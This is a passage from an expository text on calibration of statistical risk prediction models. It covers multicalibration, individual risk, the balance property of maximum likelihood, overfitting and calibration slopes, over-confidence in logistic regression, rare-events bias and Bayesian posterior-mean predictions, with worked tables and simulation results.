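Zhao and colleagues offer one way around their own result: let the forecaster use random numbers. Suppose a forecaster must give the median of a quantity for each person, and flips a coin each time to choose between an extremely high number and an extremely low one. Whatever that person's outcome, it has a 50% chance of falling below the announced median. The forecast is therefore calibrated for every individual, although it is useless in every other respect.

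To get useful forecasts, Zhao and colleagues trained neural networks for both individual calibration and sharp forecasts close to the outcome. On data about crime rates in American communities, putting more weight on calibration improved results in the worst-calibrated fifth of the test data but made the forecasts less sharp. They also simulated a bank that used such forecasts to approve loans. It did worse than a conventional bank when customers applied at random, but better when customers applied because they knew the bank had overrated them.

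Randomisation may therefore help against people who exploit predictable errors, but it is of little use to a patient. The guarantee holds over repeated draws, and averaging them into a single stable forecast removes it. The method also applies only to quantities, not yes/no events.

Multicalibration is more relevant to risk models. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, were worried about lenders. A lender could give everyone in a disadvantaged community that community's average chance of repaying. The predictions would be calibrated for the community, and its creditworthy members would still be refused loans. This is Forecast A in another setting. Multicalibration requires moderate calibration, within a small error $\alpha$, in every group on a long list of groups that may overlap. If $S_v$ is the set of people in group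 $S$ whose predicted risk is $v$, then

$$\Big| \, v - \text{average true risk in } S_v \, \Big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ on the list and every } v .$$

To achieve this, an algorithm searches for a group and a predicted value where the event rate differs from the prediction by more than the permitted error, shifts those predictions by the size of the discrepancy, and repeats the search. If these predictions cover a share $s$ of the population and are off by $d$ on average, the shift lowers the mean squared error by $sd^2$. The process must end because the error cannot fall below zero.

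If the list of groups for Forecast A includes people with the risk factor, the algorithm raises their predictions from 10% to 30%, which lowers the Brier score by $0.2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.008$. Lowering the other 800 predictions to 5% lowers the score by another $0.8 \times 0.05^2 = 0.002$, and the predictions then equal the true risks. If the list contains only groups unrelated to the risk factor, such as people born in each month, Forecast A passes without any changes.

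Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the number of cases their algorithm needs grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}} ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the population. Long lists are cheap in data, since squaring the number of groups only doubles this bound. Precision is expensive, because halving the permitted error multiplies it by about 45. (Long lists do cost computing time, which grows in proportion to the number of groups.) The effect on accuracy is small. For any given set of forecasts, there is a multicalibrated one whose mean squared error is at most $6\alpha$ worse than the best in the set.

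A list that included every individual would again require strong calibration and an impossible amount of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues present multicalibration as a compromise between group and individual calibration. For medical models, Van Calster and colleagues recommend an even weaker standard, moderate calibration. They argue that pursuing strong calibration encourages models that are too complex for the available data and may therefore give worse predictions for individuals.

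### Does a person have a true risk?

All four levels of calibration compare predictions with event rates in groups, even if the group consists only of people with identical predictor values. Some researchers doubt that predictions can be compared with anything else. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that truly individual risks do not exist, because a person's risk depends on which group is chosen (the reference class problem).

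*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, who carried a faulty BRCA1 gene and wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. On what Dawid calls a groupist view, a probability belongs to a group, so the 87% must refer to a group such as women with that gene. But Jolie also had a particular age and family history. The data don't determine which of these characteristics should define the group, and a group that matched her in every respect would contain only her.

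On an individualist view, a probability applies to a single case, and group rates follow from adding up individual risks. Dawid finds that this approach leads to essentially unique values, but only relative to a stated body of information, and that they are usually impossible to compute. He concludes that the concept of individual risk remains deeply problematic, but that people can still use it in practice if they know the pitfalls.

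Roth and colleagues take no position on what an individual probability is, and their argument allows all true probabilities to be 0 or 1. They ask what should happen when two models give the same person different probabilities. If the models disagree about many people, there must be a large group for which one model gives higher risks than the other. The models' expected totals for that group then differ, and each can be checked against the observed total.

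For the 200 people with the risk factor, Forecast A implies 20 events and Forecast B implies 80, so no event count could match both. The true risks imply about 60 events, and a count near that would be evidence against both forecasts. Shifting each model's predictions for this group to match the observed rate would make both more accurate. The two forecasters then look for the next large disagreement. Roth and colleagues prove that this process ends after a limited number of corrections, with two models that nearly agree for nearly everyone. The process needs little more data than two people would need to agree on the event rate in a single group of similar size.

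The procedure guarantees that the models will agree about most people, but not that their predictions will be correct. Two forecasters who both ignored the risk factor would agree on 10% from the start and never correct anything. The models will also still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues suggest that, because there are so few, a decision-maker could send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt.

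The procedure also assumes that both sides accept the same data, so it can remove only some of the disagreement between real models. The most varied set of ovarian tumour models fitted by Barreñada and colleagues used patients from Leuven, Rome or Malmö. Even with 10,000 patients per model, an average of 11% of the models placed a woman's risk on the opposite side of the 10% threshold for surgery from the majority. Reconciliation could narrow the differences between models of different form fitted to the same patients, but it could not determine whether a woman in Leuven should be compared with patients in Leuven or in Rome, because event rates may really differ between the two groups.

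The groupist and individualist views lead to much the same practice once a forecaster has named the population and the predictors. Choosing these still takes judgement. A narrower group resembles the person more closely, but its event rate is less certain because it contains fewer people. Forecast B's 40%, for instance, came from only 20 people.

A person's true risk therefore still means the event rate among people in a stated population who have the same values for a stated list of predictors. By this definition, leaving out a predictor that would further separate patients by risk does not in itself make a model miscalibrated.

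## Why maximum likelihood makes expected and observed totals match

The researcher's 100 records contained ten events, and the risks fitted to those records also added up to ten. The totals would also have matched exactly with four events or twenty, because of the equations that maximum likelihood estimates must satisfy.

### The score equations

Instead of the probability of the recorded outcomes, it is easier to maximise its logarithm, which turns the product over people into a sum. Someone who had the event contributes $\ln \pi_i$, which equals $\eta_i - \ln(1+e^{\eta_i})$, where $\eta_i$ is the person's linear predictor. Someone who did not have it contributes $\ln(1-\pi_i)$, which equals $-\ln(1+e^{\eta_i})$. The whole sum is therefore

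$$\ell = \sum_i \big[\, y_i\,\eta_i - \ln(1+e^{\eta_i}) \,\big].$$

At the maximum, the slope of $\ell$ with respect to every coefficient is zero. The slope of person $i$'s term with respect to $\eta_i$ is $y_i - \pi_i$, the gap between the outcome and the predicted risk. A small change in the coefficient $\beta_j$ changes $\eta_i$ by $x_{ij}$ times as much, where $x_{ij}$ is the person's value for predictor $j$. Each coefficient therefore has its own equation:

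$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{\pi}_i)\, x_{ij} = 0 .$$

Statisticians call these the score equations. The intercept has one too, with $x_{ij} = 1$ for everybody, and it reduces to

$$\sum_i y_i = \sum_i \hat{\pi}_i .$$

The observed and expected totals are equal, so O/E is exactly 1 in the development data.

If a yes/no predictor is coded 1 for people with a characteristic and 0 for people without it, those without it drop out of the sum, so the errors among those with it must add up to zero. The errors also add up to zero overall, so they must add up to zero among people without the characteristic. A model with sex and smoking as predictors therefore reproduces the number of past events among men, women, smokers and non-smokers.

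A numeric predictor such as age in years is less constraining than a yes/no predictor. Multiplying each person's age by their predicted risk and adding up the results must give the same total as adding up the ages of the people who had the event, but the number of events predicted for people under 40 can still be wrong. An insurer that wants predicted and observed events to match in every age band can enter the bands as separate yes/no predictors.

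Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth’s logistic regression with rare events*, use a table of 105 people that makes the equations easy to check:

| | No event | Event | Fitted risk | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the risk factor | 95 | 5 | 5% | 5 × 0.95 − 95 × 0.05 = 0 |
| With the risk factor | 4 | 1 | 20% | 1 × 0.80 − 4 × 0.20 = 0 |

The fitted risks add up to 100 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.20 = 6, which is the number of events. The average prediction and the event rate are both 5.71%.

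The expected and observed totals match even when the model is wrong. Wüthrich calls the process that generated the data "completely irrelevant" to the result, which depends only on how the model is fitted. A logistic regression that predicted heart attacks from patients' house numbers would also have an O/E of 1 in its development data.

### Groups that can still be wrong

The score equations cover the whole sample and the groups that the predictors define one at a time. They do not cover combinations of predictors, unless the researcher adds a term for the combination. Suppose a model of some complication has two yes/no predictors, smoking and diabetes, and the development data contain 100 patients of each type:

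| Patients | Predicted risk | Events expected | Events observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10 | 16 |
| Smoking only | 20% | 20 | 14 |
| Diabetes only | 20% | 20 | 14 |
| Both | 36% | 36 | 42 |
| All patients | | 86 | 86 |

These predictions are the maximum likelihood fit. Smokers have 56 expected events and 56 observed events, as do patients with diabetes. Non-smokers have 30 of each, as do patients without diabetes. Yet the prediction is wrong for all four combinations of smoking and diabetes status. If the researcher added a third predictor, equal to 1 only for smokers with diabetes, its score equation would make the expected and observed totals match in that group, and the other three groups would then have to match too.

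The same table shows that the equations do not make expected and observed totals match within bands of predicted risk. The model gives 200 patients a risk of 20%, which implies 40 events, but 28 occurred. Patients with the lowest prediction and those with the highest both had more events than expected. The model is therefore not moderately calibrated, even in the data used to fit it.

### Which fitting methods keep the match

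Logistic regression is a generalised linear model. To build such a model, an analyst chooses a probability distribution for the outcome and a link function, which sets the scale on which the predictors' effects add up. Each distribution has one canonical link, for which the slope of the log-likelihood simplifies to observed minus predicted, as it did above. The canonical link is the log-odds for yes/no outcomes, the logarithm for Poisson counts and the outcome's own scale for normally distributed outcomes.

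According to the general theorem, which Wüthrich credits to Nelder and Wedderburn, a generalised linear model with an intercept and the canonical link has the balance property whenever the analyst fits it by maximum likelihood. With other links it generally does not. If every case counts equally, the score equations for any link $g$ are

$$\sum_i \frac{y_i - \hat{\mu}_i}{V(\hat{\mu}_i)\, g'(\hat{\mu}_i)}\, x_{ij} = 0 ,$$

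where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the predicted mean, $V$ describes how the outcome's variance depends on its mean, and $g'$ is the slope of the link function. With the canonical link the denominator is 1. With any other link, some people's errors count more than others'. The weighted errors add up to zero, but the plain errors usually don't.

For example, epidemiologists sometimes use a logarithmic link for yes/no outcomes because the coefficients then translate directly into risk ratios. The denominator becomes $1-\hat{\mu}_i$, so an error at a predicted risk of 90% gets ten times the weight of an error near 0%. If three groups of 100 people have a single predictor equal to 0, 1 and 2, and 10, 10 and 90 events occur in them respectively, the fitted risks are 4.3%, 19.6% and 89.4%. These risks imply about 113 events, compared with the 110 that occurred. Logistic regression would also fit these data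 imperfectly, but its expected total would be 110.

Penalties are another way to lose the match, or part of it. Ridge regression subtracts $\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2$ from the log-likelihood, which pulls the coefficients toward zero, and a larger $\lambda$ pulls harder. Charpentier and colleagues name ridge and the lasso, which penalises $\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$ instead, as methods that give up balance to get more stable results. Puhr and colleagues point out that ridge regression still preserves the average prediction, because the penalty leaves out the intercept. The ridge score equations show how both can be right:

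$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat{\pi}_i) = 0 , \qquad \sum_i (y_i-\hat{\pi}_i)\,x_{ij} = 2\lambda\beta_j .$$

With a ridge or lasso penalty, the overall total still matches, but the totals within groups no longer do. In the table of 105 people, a ridge penalty with $\lambda = 0.14$ gives risks of about 5.3% without the risk factor and 14% with it. The expected total is still six events, but only 0.7 are expected among the five people with the risk factor, where one occurred. With the lasso, for every yes/no predictor that stays in the model, the expected and observed totals among people with a "yes" differ by exactly $\lambda$ events, as long as the analyst has not rescaled the predictors.

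Firth's method, a different penalty, does change the expected total. Researchers use it for small samples, partly because it gives finite coefficients when maximum likelihood does not, such as when everyone with a risk factor had the event. In a two-by-two table, it amounts to adding half a person to each cell. Puhr and colleagues show that the fitted risks in their table become 5.44% and 25%, with an average of 6.38%, about 12% too high. The four half-people have an event rate of 50%, so they push the average toward 50%, and the distortion is worst when real events are few. Adjusting the intercept afterwards restores the total, and Ebrahim used the resulting method as the reference in the simulation described earlier.

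Neural networks and boosted trees lose the match for a different reason. Their developers usually improve the fit in small steps and stop when predictions for a separate set of cases no longer get better. The score equations hold only at the maximum, so a model whose fitting stops short of it need not satisfy them. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026), which uses neural networks to predict what insurance claims will eventually cost, describes the resulting bias as well known. *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) models accident insurance claims with a linear regression fitted by least squares, which has the balance property, and with a neural network, which does not. Both papers rescale their networks' predictions to restore the balance property.

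Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the usual measure of fit causes the mismatch, since a very flexible model can score well on it while predicting too low a total. For claim counts, this cannot explain a mismatch in the training data. If every prediction is multiplied by the same constant, the Poisson measure of fit is best when the predictions add up to the observed total. A model whose total is too low would therefore fit better if its predictions were scaled up, which suggests that the cause is early stopping or some other restriction on the fitting.

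The match can also fail in conventional statistics. In *Insurance pricing with hierarchically structured data*, Campo and Antonio (2022) priced workers' compensation insurance for a Belgian insurer. Because some industries have few claims, they used mixed models, which estimate an effect for each industry and pull it toward the average. Linear mixed models have the balance property, but most generalised linear mixed models do not, and Campo and Antonio had to adjust the intercept of every one they fitted to the claim costs.

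### Past data and new data

The score equations guarantee a match only in the data used to fit the model, while users want predictions for other people. If those people come from the same population, the totals also match apart from sampling error, which is large when there are few events. Suppose the researcher's 100 records had contained five events among the 80 people without the risk factor and eight among the 20 with it. Maximum likelihood would give risks of 6.25% and 40%, and O/E in the 100 records would be 1. But in the population of 1,000, the model would predict 130 events when the true risks imply 100, an O/E of 0.77.

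The number of events in such a sample typically differs from ten by about three, so the predicted total for new people is typically off by nearly 30%. Forecast B's total was right for the population only because its sample happened to contain exactly ten events. With 10,000 records and about 1,000 events, the typical error would be just under 3%.

Ebrahim's simulation shows that these errors tend to cancel over many samples, even when the model has the wrong form. With a 3% event rate and 3,000 patients in the development data, the logistic reference method had a median calibration intercept within 0.01 of zero for each of four patterns of risk, although it could represent only one of them correctly. Individual samples were less reliable, and at most half of them produced a model that was close to the truth on average prediction, intercept and slope together.

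A method without this property may also get the total right. Ebrahim tested three neural networks pretrained on simulated tables. They take the development data as input and make predictions without fitting coefficients to it, so no score equation applies. In the same setting, the totals from TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 were about as accurate as those from logistic regression. TabICLv2's average prediction was about 2.4%, a fifth below the true 3%. Much of this error seems to come from a default setting that makes its predictions more extreme, which lowers most of them when events are rare.

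Insurance data show a similar pattern. Chevalier and Côté (2025), in *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction*, fitted models of claim counts to five datasets and tested them on held-out policies. A generalised linear model with the canonical link predicted a total within 1.6% of the actual number of claims in every dataset, but in three of the five it failed a test of whether claims matched predictions at each level of predicted risk. Tests on large datasets can detect trivial errors, but the smallest dataset was among the three, so size alone doesn't explain these failures.

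Chevalier and Côté also tested nine versions of boosted trees, after rescaling the predictions to match the total in the training data. Seven stayed within about 3% of the actual total in all five datasets, but LightGBM predicted between 12% and 54% too few claims. Matching the total in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee a match on other data, even other policies from the same dataset.

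A match between expected and observed totals in the development data does not imply a match in a different population. Ebrahim fitted models to stroke patients in the United Kingdom, 80% of whom died or were left dependent on others, and tested them on patients in other countries, where the figure was 55%. Ebrahim also fitted models to hospital admissions with a death rate of 4.9% and tested them on new admissions that met a stricter definition of sepsis and had a death rate of 19%. In both tests, every model's predicted total was badly wrong, too high for stroke and too low for sepsis, however many patients the development data contained. A model that still predicted an average risk of 4.9% in the second test would have an O/E of nearly 4.

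The calibration slope is no more informative than O/E when researchers calculate it on the development data. In the regression of outcomes on the model's linear predictor $\hat{\eta}_i$, an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 are the maximum likelihood solution if the errors add up to zero both on their own and after multiplication by $\hat{\eta}_i$. The intercept's equation settles the first condition. For the second, $\hat{\eta}_i$ is just a weighted sum of the predictors, so

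$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat{\pi}_i)\,\hat{\eta}_i = \sum_j \hat{\beta}_j \sum_i (y_i-\hat{\pi}_i)\,x_{ij} = 0 ,$$

where the sum over $j$ includes the intercept. Every inner sum is zero by the score equations, so the slope is always 1. The model of smoking and diabetes has a slope of exactly 1 in its development data, and so does the model based on house numbers.

Ridge regression looks worse by this measure, with a slope of 1.46 in the table of 105 people. That would normally mean that its predictions are not extreme enough, but the slope compares them with recorded event rates, which are partly due to chance. The maximum likelihood estimate of 20% for people with the risk factor comes from one event among five people, which is compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%.

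## Why the same fit makes individual probabilities too extreme

Maximum likelihood fits chance patterns in the development data as closely as real ones, which is called overfitting. For example, a predicted risk of 20% based on one event among five people may reflect chance more than the risk factor. Overfitting spreads the predictions too widely, so in new data high predicted risks tend to be too high and low ones too low, while the total number of predicted events stays about right.

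### How chance spreads the predictions

Suppose everyone in a population has a 10% risk, and a researcher with 100 records uses a predictor unrelated to risk, whether a person's birthday falls on an odd or an even date. Each group has 50 people, and there are ten events in total. The events split 5–5 only about a quarter of the time. About a third of the time they split 7–3 or more unevenly, and a 7–3 split gives predicted risks of 14% and 6%. These predictions still add up to the ten events observed. In new data, though, both groups have an event rate of 10%, so the high prediction is too high and the low one too low. If the extra events had fallen in the other group, the predictions would have been swapped but just as extreme.

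Chance can make a real effect look smaller than it is, as well as larger. Forecast B came from a sample with two events among the 80 people without the risk factor and eight among the 20 with it. With six and four events instead, the predicted risks would have been 7.5% and 20%, which are too close together (a calibration slope of 1.86). On average, though, estimation error widens the spread of the predictions, because that spread depends on the squares of the coefficients. If the true coefficient is $\beta$ and the estimate is $\beta + e$, with an error $e$ that averages zero, the square of the estimate averages $\beta^2$ plus the variance of $e$. Every extra predictor widens the predictions further.

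A rough formula for the calibration slope in new data follows from this. Take $d$ uncorrelated predictors, each with a standard deviation of 1. The true linear predictor then has variance $S = \sum_j \beta_j^2$. With $n$ cases, each estimated coefficient has an error variance of about $1/(nv)$, where $v$ is the average of $\pi(1-\pi)$. The fitted linear predictor therefore has a variance of about $S + d/(nv)$, but only the part $S$ reflects real differences in risk, so

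$$\text{slope} \approx \frac{S}{S + d/(nv)} .$$

When events are rare, $nv$ is close to the number of events. The slope then depends on the number of events per predictor, regardless of the total number of cases.

### How large the effect is

Puhr and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets for each of many settings, with ten predictors and a logistic model of the correct form. In the settings with stronger effects, having a yes/no characteristic doubled or halved the odds of the event. In the settings with weaker effects, the coefficients were half as large. The table gives the average calibration slopes for maximum likelihood, with standard deviations across datasets in brackets.

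| Cases | Event rate | Expected events | Slope, weaker effects | Slope, stronger effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 25 | 0.43 (0.16) | 0.80 (0.18) |
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 0.61 (0.16) | 0.87 (0.13) |
| 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 0.51 (0.17) | 0.85 (0.20) |
| 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 0.71 (0.19) | 0.92 (0.14) |
| 3,000 | 5% | 150 | 0.86 (0.14) | 0.97 (0.09) |

The first and third rows have similar slopes because they have similar numbers of events, although one has six times as many cases. The rough formula is also fairly accurate here, if we choose $S$ to match the 0.80 in the first row and divide it by four for the weaker effects. It gives 0.50 where the simulation found 0.43, and it comes within 0.05 of the other eight slopes.

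A slope of 0.43 is a serious error. If predictions near the 5% average are about right, a predicted risk of 15% corresponds to an event rate of about 8%, and a predicted risk of 2% corresponds to a rate of about 3.4%.

None of this is visible in the total. With 500 cases and a 5% event rate, the average bias of the predictions was at most 0.01 percentage points, but the typical error for an individual (the root mean squared error) was 4.0 points with weaker effects and 4.7 with stronger ones. Those errors are nearly as large as the average risk. With 3,000 cases and the same event rate, the typical errors were still 1.6 and 1.9 points.

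Predictions can be too extreme even if each person's prediction is unbiased, meaning that it would equal their true risk on average if the model were refitted to many samples. In any one sample, chance makes some predictions too high and others too low. Those that are too high are overrepresented among the highest predictions, and those that are too low are overrepresented among the lowest.

The standard deviations in the table matter too, because a researcher usually has one dataset and gets one slope. In *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025) note that researchers commonly plan for a slope that averages 0.9 across possible samples. They propose planning instead for a high chance, such as 80%, that the slope falls in an acceptable range, such as 0.85 to 1.15. In the table's setting with an average slope of 0.87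 and a standard deviation of 0.13, only about 55% of models would have a slope in that range, assuming the slopes are roughly normally distributed. Pavlou and colleagues add that the usual sample size formula gives far too few cases when the predictors separate high-risk from low-risk patients well.

### A proof for correctly specified models

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that ordinary logistic regression makes predictions that are too extreme, even when its formula is exactly right and there are far more cases than predictors. Machine-learning researchers call this fault over-confidence and have often blamed it on models having more parameters than cases.

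Their theorem assumes that the predictors are independent and normally distributed, that the true model is logistic with no intercept (so half of all people have the event), and that the researcher uses no penalty. The number of cases $n$ and the number of predictors $d$ both grow without limit, while their ratio $d/n$ approaches a small fixed value. Then, for any predicted risk $p$ above 50%,

$$p - \Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat{\pi} = p) \;\approx\; C_p\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0 .$$

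For predictions above 50%, the event rate is lower than the prediction by an amount roughly proportional to the number of predictors per case. By symmetry, predictions below 50% are too low.

The proof starts by treating the true coefficients $\beta$ and the fitted ones $\hat{\beta}$ as two arrows in $d$-dimensional space. With normally distributed predictors, only the lengths of the arrows and the angle $\theta$ between them matter. Consider all the new people whose fitted log-odds equal some value $\ell$. Their true log-odds vary, with mean $c\,\ell$ and standard deviation $s$, where

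$$c = \frac{|\beta|\cos\theta}{|\hat{\beta}|}, \qquad s = |\beta|\sin\theta .$$

Their event rate is the average of the probabilities corresponding to those true log-odds. As $n$ and $d$ grow, the length of the fitted coefficient vector and its angle to the true vector approach fixed values, which Bai and colleagues calculate for small $d/n$.

Two things pull the event rate toward 50%. First, $c$ is below 1 because the fitted arrow is too long for how well it lines up with the true one, which is the same shrinking slope as in the rough formula. Second, the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 100%, so among people whose fitted risk is above 50%, those with higher true log-odds than average gain less probability than those with lower log-odds lose.

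For example, with 100 predictors, 2,000 cases and a true linear predictor whose standard deviation is 1, the rough formula gives a slope of about 0.8, and $s$ is about 0.44. The event then occurs in roughly 85% of cases with a predicted risk of 90%.

Bai and colleagues also simulated data with 100 predictors and between 400 and 10,000 cases. At every sample size, the predictions were too extreme by almost exactly the amount the theory gives. The result also seems to hold when the theory's assumptions fail. The researchers fitted multiclass logistic regression to 25,000 small photographs, each described by 3,072 numbers, and its predictions on new photographs were again over-confident.

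Over-confidence isn't mathematically inevitable, though. Bai and colleagues constructed a different S-shaped curve for which predictions between 50% and 51% were slightly too close to 50%. The theorem also concerns models with a substantial number of predictors relative to the sample size. In the older theory, where the number of predictors stays fixed as the number of cases grows, the error at a given predicted risk is about as likely to be positive as negative. This fits the example with a single strong risk factor, where another sample would have given predictions that were too close together.

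Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, extended the analysis to ridge regression, using a slightly different curve from the logistic one. They found that a suitable penalty can reduce the over-confidence. In their setting, a classifier that averages over all plausible coefficients is calibrated if its assumptions about how the data arose are correct.

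### Correcting the spread afterwards

A researcher who knew $c$ and $s$ could replace each prediction with the event rate that Bai and colleagues' argument implies for it. Li and Sur (2025) do this in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* by using the data to estimate the angle between the fitted and true coefficients. The larger this angle, the closer their corrected predictions are to the overall event rate. They prove that these predictions become calibrated as the numbers of cases and predictors grow together, and that no other correction based on the same fitted log-odds comes closer to the true risks on average.

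Li and Sur also studied Platt scaling, a much older method that fits the regression defining the calibration slope to a separate set of cases, then uses the intercept and slope to correct the predictions. They prove that Platt scaling approaches their correction as the separate set grows, if the true curve is a probit, which closely resembles the logistic curve. The separate set has to be large. In a simulation with 1,000 development cases and 2,000 predictors, Platt scaling with 100 extra cases left the predictions poorly calibrated, while a far larger set corrected them.

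Li and Sur then took six real datasets, kept the predictor values and simulated the outcomes. The average gap between predictions and event rates was 12 to 17 percentage points before correction. It fell to between 1.3 and 3.0 points with their method and to between 2.4 and 9.3 with Platt scaling on 100 extra cases. But their estimate of the angle was unstable on real predictors, so they used the true angle, which is unknown in practice. This makes the comparison too favourable to their method. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives a theoretical guarantee for a more flexible correction that, like Platt scaling, needs separate data.

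All these guarantees concern moderate calibration, not individual-level calibration. Correcting the 90% predictions in the example to 85% would make them right on average. But the true log-odds of the people who received them would still have a standard deviation of 0.44, so about a third of those people would have a true risk below 79% or above 90%.

### One patient, many possible models

The chance errors that spread predictions within a sample also make one patient's prediction vary from sample to sample. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated a population with an overall risk of 50%, one useful predictor and ten useless ones. They drew 1,000 samples of 100 people and fitted a lasso model to each. The average predicted risk was fairly stable, between 42% and 58% for 95% of the models. For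 one person whose true risk was about 50%, the predictions ranged from 14% to 85%.

With samples of 5,000 people, the average prediction ranged only from 49% to 51%, but predictions for a person with a true risk of 50% still varied by about ten points in either direction. Predicting the total accurately takes much less data than predicting each person's risk accurately, because the total depends mainly on the event rate, while errors in all the coefficients affect each person's predicted risk.

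Researchers can imitate repeated sampling with real patients by bootstrapping the data and refitting the model to each bootstrap sample. Riley and Collins did this with the GUSTO-I heart attack data, using unpenalised logistic regression with seven predictors. In a subset of 300 patients with 21 deaths, the refitted models' estimates ranged from 10% to 80% for a patient whose original estimated risk was 50%. The average change in a patient's prediction was 3 percentage points, compared with 0.27 points in the full dataset of 40,830 patients.

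A penalty reduces this instability but does not eliminate it. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, fitted lasso models to the same data. With 500 patients, the refitted models gave someone with an estimated risk of 20% anything from about 0 to 80%. With all 40,830, the range was 15% to 25%. These ranges include the most extreme models, and the average change with 500 patients was only 2.3 percentage points. Still, the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients revealed little of this instability. It was 0.82 for the original model and between 0.77 and 0.82 for 95% of the refitted models.

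Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that models should therefore come with a measure of uncertainty for each prediction. CRASH, an online calculator for patients with traumatic brain injury, already does this. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT, another calculator for the same condition, gives only a single figure. Riley and colleagues think that doctors need not always share the interval with patients, but that it should be available to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

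### Errors that more data do not remove

Overfitting fades as the number of cases per predictor grows. Errors caused by a formula of the wrong form do not. With unlimited data, the score equations become statements about averages over the whole population:

$$\text{average of } \big(\pi(x) - \hat{\pi}(x)\big)\,x_j = 0 \quad \text{for the intercept and every predictor } j ,$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the true risk of people with predictor values $x$. As in the development data, these averages can all be zero while the predictions for particular combinations of characteristics are wrong.

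Suppose the event rates in the table for the smoking and diabetes example are the true risks: 16% for patients with neither, 14% for those with only one and 42% for those with both. A model without a term for the combination would predict 10%, 20% and 36% even if it were fitted to a million patients. Every prediction would be off by six percentage points, giving a mean squared error of 0.0036. That is worse than Forecast B's 0.0025, even though chance would have contributed almost nothing to the error.

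The predictions are too low for patients with neither characteristic or both, and too high for those with only one. This pattern differs from that of overfitting, and the model's O/E and calibration slope would both be 1 even in new data from the same population. Adding a term for the combination would correct this model, but each added term is another coefficient to estimate, so a researcher with few events can easily replace these errors with those of overfitting.

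### Whether logistic regression underestimates rare events

Political scientists often encounter King and Zeng's warning, in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), that logistic regression can "sharply underestimate the probability of rare events". King and Zeng had in mind data such as their own 303,814 observations on pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. The warning seems to contradict the score equations, because maximum likelihood would make the predicted number of wars in those data exactly 1,042.

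An estimated probability can be unbiased even when its log-odds are biased. In a model with only an intercept, everyone's predicted risk is the event rate in the sample, which equals the true risk on average over many samples. The estimated intercept is the log-odds of that rate, and it is biased. Suppose the true risk is 10% and two samples have event rates of 5% and 15%. The estimated probabilities average 10%, but their log-odds are −2.94 and −1.73, which average −2.34, below the true −2.20. Log-odds fall faster below 10% than they rise above it, so the low sample pulls the average down more than the high sample pulls it up.

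For a true risk $\pi$ and $n$ cases, a standard approximation based on the curvature of the log-odds gives a bias of

$$E(\hat{\beta}_0) - \beta_0 \approx \frac{\pi - 0.5}{n\,\pi(1-\pi)} .$$

King and Zeng obtain the same expression, with the average risk in place of $\pi$, for a model with one predictor whose coefficient is already known. The bias is negative when the event's probability is below one half. For rare events it is about −1 divided by twice the number of events, which is −0.05 with ten events and −0.0005 with 1,042. This bias is on the log-odds scale, and in the intercept-only model it disappears when the estimates are converted back to probabilities.

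With predictors in the model, the probability at particular predictor values can be too low on average, but not for every case. In every sample the errors add up to zero across the development cases, so if the model tends to underestimate the risk of some cases, it must tend to overestimate the risk of others. King and Zeng point to this constraint. In their simulations with 1,000 cases and a 2.8% event rate, the estimated intercept was too low on average and the coefficient of the predictor too high, partly to compensate. Their claim is therefore about the coefficients and the risks of particular cases, not the predicted total. They also recommend raising small predicted probabilities to allow for uncertainty in the coefficients, which makes the predicted total higher than the number of events observed.

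## Averaging over uncertain coefficients instead of plugging in one estimate

The correction King and Zeng recommend for small probabilities is an example of a more general method. In that method, a forecaster averages the risks calculated from all plausible sets of coefficients, giving more weight to the more plausible sets, instead of plugging in one set.

### Prior, posterior and posterior mean

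The method is Bayesian, which means that it describes uncertainty about the coefficients $\beta$ with probabilities. The researcher starts with a prior, a distribution that states how plausible each set of coefficients is before seeing the development data $D$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data under each set, which is the quantity that maximum likelihood maximises:

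$$p(\beta \mid D) \propto p(\beta)\, p(D \mid \beta) .$$

The result is the posterior, which states how plausible each set is after seeing the data. The posterior mean prediction for someone with predictor values $x$ is the average risk under this distribution:

$$\bar{\pi}(x) = \int \pi(x;\beta)\, p(\beta \mid D)\, d\beta .$$

Suppose none of ten people had an event. The maximum likelihood estimate of the risk is 0%, which would mean the event is impossible. A researcher who considered every risk from 0 to 100% equally plausible beforehand would get a posterior mean of 1/12, or 8.3%. With the same prior, the posterior mean after $r$ events in $n$ cases is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) includes this formula as an example. Someone with good reason to expect a risk below 1% would use a different prior and get a much lower figure. With no events in 1,000 people,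 the formula gives 0.1%, and the choice of prior makes less difference in absolute terms.

The mean has a justification that other summaries of the posterior lack. If a forecaster announces $q$ when the risk $\pi$ is uncertain, the expected squared error is

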